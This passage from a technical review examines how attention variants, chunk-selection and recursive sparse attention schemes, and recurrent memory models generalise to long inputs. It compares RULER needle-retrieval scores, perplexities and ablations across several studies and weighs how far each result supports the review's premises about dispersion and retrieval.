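Vasylenko and colleagues tested the conclusion by training 24-layer language models with 420 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of text, in contexts of 2,048 tokens. The models use NAPE and differ in their attention function.

The retrieval tests come from RULER, a benchmark of 13 artificial long-text tasks. Its needle tests, in which the model has to find the number that belongs to a given word, resemble Nakanishi's retrieval test. The filler text is a few repeated sentences in the simplest version and essays in the harder one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers out of 500 answers at each length.

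| Attention | Simple, 2K tokens | Simple, 4K | Simple, 8K | Simple, 16K | Harder, 2K | Harder, 4K | Harder, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 94.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 100 | 4.8 | 0 |
| SSMax | 99.8 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 99.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
| α-entmax | 99.8 | 89.0 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

At 16K tokens, the four methods rank in the same order on the simple test as on recall at 65,536 tokens. From best to worst, they are ASEntmax, SSMax, α-entmax and softmax. Four methods can finish in 24 different orders, so a complete match is some evidence that recall predicts needle retrieval, though α-entmax beats softmax by only two answers out of 500, which weakens that evidence. Still, in both tests softmax is ahead of α-entmax at moderate lengths and falls behind it at greater ones.

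The length multiples that attention mechanisms handle on artificial tasks do not carry over to language models. On recall, softmax was still 80% accurate at 256 times the training length, but the softmax language model is down to 11% at 4 times. ASEntmax, nearly perfect on recall at 1024 times the training length, finds only a quarter of the needles hidden in essays at 4 times. The choice of artificial task also matters, since anyone choosing a mechanism by its copying results would have picked SSMax.

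The four models also help separate the effect of exact zeros from that of scaling. On the simple test at 8K, scaling the scores with length adds about 80 points with either softmax or α-entmax. Changing softmax to α-entmax adds about 10 points without scaling and 8 with it. Dispersion is therefore an obstacle in these language models, but exact zeros do little to remove it on this test. In essays at 4K, either change on its own adds about 60 points. The remaining advantage of ASEntmax over SSMax could come from its zeros or from its content-dependent scaling, and comparing these four models does not show which.

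The comparison leaves out top-k attention, which is a pity given how badly it did on long recall inputs. The comparison also reports only one figure per method, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Santos and colleagues trained Memory Mosaics of several depths on simple children's stories. With one layer, sparsemax and α-entmax reached a lower validation loss than softmax or top-k softmax, and they still did with eight layers. With 12 layers, every method except normalised ReLU and uniform nearest-neighbour attention reached about the same loss. Extra layers can apparently compensate for a less suitable attention function.

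That experiment did not test longer inputs, so it does not settle whether the second premise holds. The 420-million-parameter models are twice as deep, and they too perform almost identically at their training length, with perplexities between 16.9 and 17.1 on scientific papers from arXiv. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 17 corresponds to choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. But the extra depth closed the gap between models only at the training length. At eight times that length, their needle scores range from 0.8% to 97.4%.

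How far this continues as models grow is unknown. Santos and colleagues note that all their models have fewer than a billion parameters and that larger experiments are needed. The comparison of four attention functions used models with 420 million parameters, so it doesn't show how the functions would compare in models many times larger.

### Selecting chunks of text

Several larger systems use a fixed budget and still work on inputs far longer than those in training. They select chunks of text, and the way they train this selection differs from cutting off low attention scores.

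One of them is grouped cross attention, which Hu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Length-Generalizable Attention via Causal Retrieval for Long-Context Language Modeling*, built into models of 128 million parameters. It works as follows:

1. The model divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens and computes a summary vector for each.
2. At the end of a chunk, it compares that chunk's vector with the summaries of all earlier chunks and selects the eight with the highest relevance scores.
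3. Each token in the next chunk attends to the eight selected chunks separately. The model then averages the eight results, weighted by a softmax over the relevance scores.

The last step multiplies the retrieved information by the relevance scores, so the scores get a gradient from the prediction error during training. In earlier retrieval models they got none, because they only determined which chunks to read. During training the model also adds random noise to the scores before selecting, so that it sometimes selects chunks it would otherwise skip.

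Learning the scores this way lowered the model's perplexity on a set of books to 14.05. With scores from an existing retrieval model, perplexity was 14.55, no better than with chunks picked at random (14.53).

After training on contexts of 16,000 tokens, the models found a single needle every time in contexts of 16 million tokens, 1,000 times the training length. In a harder test, the model must retrieve one fact to find a second. At 4 million tokens, a model that selects chunks once per pass through its layers answered 34% of these questions correctly, and one that selects them twice answered 79%.

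*Landmark Attention*, an older method that also selects chunks, scored 96% on the single-needle test at 32,000 tokens but zero at 64,000. Hu and colleagues speculate that it failed because it selects chunks for one token at a time, and a single token carries too little information to identify the relevant chunk. Later results make that explanation doubtful, because the method in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (Leng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) selects chunks for every token and reaches even greater lengths.

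The models use hierarchical sparse attention, which first chooses chunks by their summaries and then applies ordinary attention inside each chosen chunk. A separate sliding window covers the latest 512 tokens. The models have about 240 million parameters and were trained on 4,000-token contexts, then fine-tuned on the test tasks. On three RULER tasks, the best model averages 87.9% at 4,000 tokens and 79.8% at 32 million, about 8,000 times the training length. A Llama-style model with YaRN scores 85.0% at 4,000 tokens and zero at 32,000.

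The selection does not automatically keep working at such lengths. Leng and colleagues found that two additions account for most of the difference. The first is a small encoder network that computes the chunk summaries, with a special token used only to collect the summary. The second is that the retrieved information passes through the feed-forward network before reaching the main vector, instead of going there directly. Without either addition, the average is 60.9% at 4,000 tokens and 21.0% at 32 million.

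Even the weaker versions usually had the right chunk among their top eight at 8 million tokens, but the versions differed in how high they ranked it. The lower it ranked, the less often the model answered correctly, as in the block-selection models discussed under top-k attention.

Another experiment, by Leng and colleagues, may help explain why top-k recall failed so suddenly. They trained one model to select eight chunks and another to select 64. A training context of 4,096 tokens contains exactly 64 chunks, so the second model could read practically everything in training and had to leave chunks out only on longer inputs. The 64-chunk model did better than the eight-chunk model at 4,000 tokens (93.9% against 87.9%) but worse at 32 million (69.7% against 79.8%). The top-k recall networks with k = 32 also had only a mild cutoff in training, so the experiment supports the idea that a cutoff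 works on long inputs only if it is already severe in training.

However, a model that selected eight chunks but trained on 8,192 tokens, and so had an even more severe cutoff, scored only 61.7% at 32 million tokens. It had been ahead up to 1 million. Leng and colleagues describe longer training contexts as a steady improvement, but their figures at 8 million and 32 million tokens contradict this. Each result comes from a single model, and the printed percentages suggest fewer than a hundred test examples per task at the greatest length, so the exact ranking there is not very reliable.

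### Recursive Sparse Attention

Scoring every chunk still takes a lot of computation when there are millions of tokens. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by arranging the text as a tree. Every 16 consecutive tokens form a node, every 16 nodes form a larger node, and so on. Each node has a key that summarises the tokens below it and a value that averages the values of its 16 parts.

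For a query at the end of a million tokens, the procedure is:

1. Score the 3,907 nodes at the top level, each of which covers up to 256 tokens, and select 256 of them.
2. Score the roughly 4,100 smaller nodes inside those, each covering 16 tokens, and again select 256.
3. Attend to the 4,096 individual tokens inside the final selection, along with the summaries of all the nodes that lost out in the first two steps.

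The query thus attends to 11,575 entries, about 1.2% of the text. A token outside the selection still contributes through the summary of a larger node, so the cutoff is softer than in plain top-k.

The method also changes RoPE so that each entry's position is its place in the current list of candidates. No list has more than 4,096 entries, so a query never involves a distance that was missing from training, no matter how long the text is.

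Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it further at its original length of 32,000 tokens. For comparison, they trained two other versions on the same data, one dense and one with DeepSeek's sparse attention, a form of top-k in which a small separate component scores the tokens. Both comparison models need an additional method to handle long distances, either YaRN, which slows some of RoPE's rotations, or DCA, which divides the text into pieces so that it can reuse position numbers seen in training. The table shows average scores on all 13 RULER tasks.

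| Method | 32K tokens | 131K | 524K | 1M | 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Sparse Attention | 94.7 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 49.3 |
| Dense, DCA | 94.6 | 78.5 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-style top-k, DCA | 95.2 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 36.8 | 22.6 |
| Dense, YaRN | 94.5 | 80.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-style top-k, YaRN | 95.3 | 80.5 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

Position encoding is the most obvious bottleneck here, as it was on recall. Replacing YaRN with DCA raises the dense model's score from 1.6 to 40.0 at a million tokens. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary RoPE in their method, it scored 1.0 at 131,000 tokens.

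Once the positions are in order, the DeepSeek-style top-k model, which attends to 11,575 tokens instead of a million, scores three points lower than the dense model. That difference means little with only 16 examples per task at this length, but there is no sign of a large benefit from discarding 99% of the tokens. If dispersion were the main remaining problem, one would expect top-k selection to beat dense attention, so the result counts against the first premise, at least for models of this kind.

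The quality of the ranking seems to matter more. In Recursive Sparse Attention, a small network computes each node's key. Wang and colleagues train it so that a node's score reflects how much attention the original dense model gives the tokens below that node. Removing the nonlinear part of this network lowers performance by 3.3 points at 131,000 tokens and by 23.4 points at a million, which exceeds the method's lead over dense attention with DCA. Removing the summaries of unselected nodes lowers performance by only about two points on average between 131,000 and a million tokens.

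Raising the trained model's selection budget from 256 to 512 nodes per level also improved its score at every length up to a million tokens, whereas doubling k made almost no difference to recall in the small transformers.

### How much of a long text is a needle?

The third premise, that long texts mostly require sharp retrieval, is the weakest. Results from the four models of Vasylenko and colleagues cast doubt on it. On arXiv papers at 16,000 tokens, perplexity is 12.7 for softmax, 12.3 for SSMax, 10.1 for α-entmax and 10.0 for ASEntmax. So α-entmax predicts long papers almost as well as ASEntmax and clearly better than SSMax, even though it finds only 1.2% of the needles at that length, compared with 75.2% for SSMax. The four models rank in the same order on medical papers from PubMed.

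Retrieval has little effect on average prediction error because few tokens can be predicted by recalling earlier text. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the total in the comparison by Arora and colleagues. The hard cutoff that α-entmax creates in ALiBi heads may protect predictions that depend on nearby words without helping the model find the needle in a needle-in-a-haystack test.

RULER itself contains tasks other than finding one fact, and the results differ enormously. At a million tokens, Recursive Sparse Attention scores 100% on the simplest needle test. It scores 23.1% when the model has to list the most common words in the text, down from 84.8% at 131,000 tokens. Selecting a few tokens is no way to count words scattered all over a document. (Dense attention with DCA does worse still, at 2.5%, so attending to everything is no guarantee either.)

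In the two RULER tasks closest to MQMTAR, the filler consists entirely of other needles with different keys. Recursive Sparse Attention scores 25.0% and 6.2% on these tasks at a million tokens, and the second score is one correct answer out of 16. A perfect score on the simplest needle test is therefore poor evidence that a language model can do associative recall at the same length.

The advantage also shrinks on real books. Wang and colleagues tested the methods on multiple-choice questions about novels of 70,000 to 746,000 tokens. Recursive Sparse Attention answered 66.8% correctly, and dense attention with DCA answered 62.4%. InfiniteHiP, a selection method that needs no extra training, reached 66.4%, although it trails Recursive Sparse Attention by 20 points on RULER at 524,000 tokens. A large improvement on artificial retrieval can apparently bring very little improvement on questions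 people might ask about a book.

### Recurrent models with a fixed memory

Every system above keeps the whole text in some form. For Qwen3-4B, the keys and values of a million tokens take up 137 GiB. A recurrent model's memory stays the same size however long the text is, and the model has no attention weights to spread over a growing number of tokens.

In the models that Zou and colleagues compared, the memory is a matrix S. To look something up, the model multiplies the matrix by a query. To store a value v under a key k, Kaczmarz Linear Attention (KLA) and its predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, first check what the matrix already returns for k and then write a correction:

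S_new = S + β k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

The model can also let the old contents fade before each write. Gated DeltaNet learns the step size β, while KLA sets it to a learned number divided by the squared length of the key. If that number is 1 and we ignore a small constant for numerical stability, the matrix returns exactly v for k after the write.

Each correction can disturb what the model stored earlier under similar keys. The model avoids dispersion, but its capacity is limited. If each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be linearly independent, so the matrix can return at most d arbitrary pairs exactly.

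The results fit this description. With a single needle to remember, KLA's accuracy is 100% from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and Gated DeltaNet's is about 98%. When the models are trained at 256 tokens on associative recall with many pairs, KLA's accuracy falls from 99.0% at 256 tokens to 73.8% at 2,048. At 2,048 tokens, Gated DeltaNet reaches 66.8% and Mamba2, another recurrent model, reaches 64.3%. Widening the stored values, and with them the matrix, raised KLA's accuracy at 2,048 tokens from 72.0% to as much as 95.4%, but made its perplexity in a short language-modelling run about nine times worse.

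Mamba2's results depend heavily on the training setup. It found almost no needles at any length in Zou and colleagues' tests, but in Leng and colleagues' tests it found 99.5% at 4,000 tokens and 1.5% at 32,000.

Palindromes are harder for a fixed-size memory because the model must retain every token in order. The best models still have accuracy above 98% at 1,024 tokens, but the best score at 2,048 is 80.7%, and KLA does slightly worse than Gated DeltaNet at that length. Zou and colleagues suggest that reversal may need something other than a better step size. Predicting ordinary text is much less demanding. KLA's perplexity rises only from 40.0 at its training length of 4,000 tokens to 43.6 at 65,000, even though its memory stays the same size.
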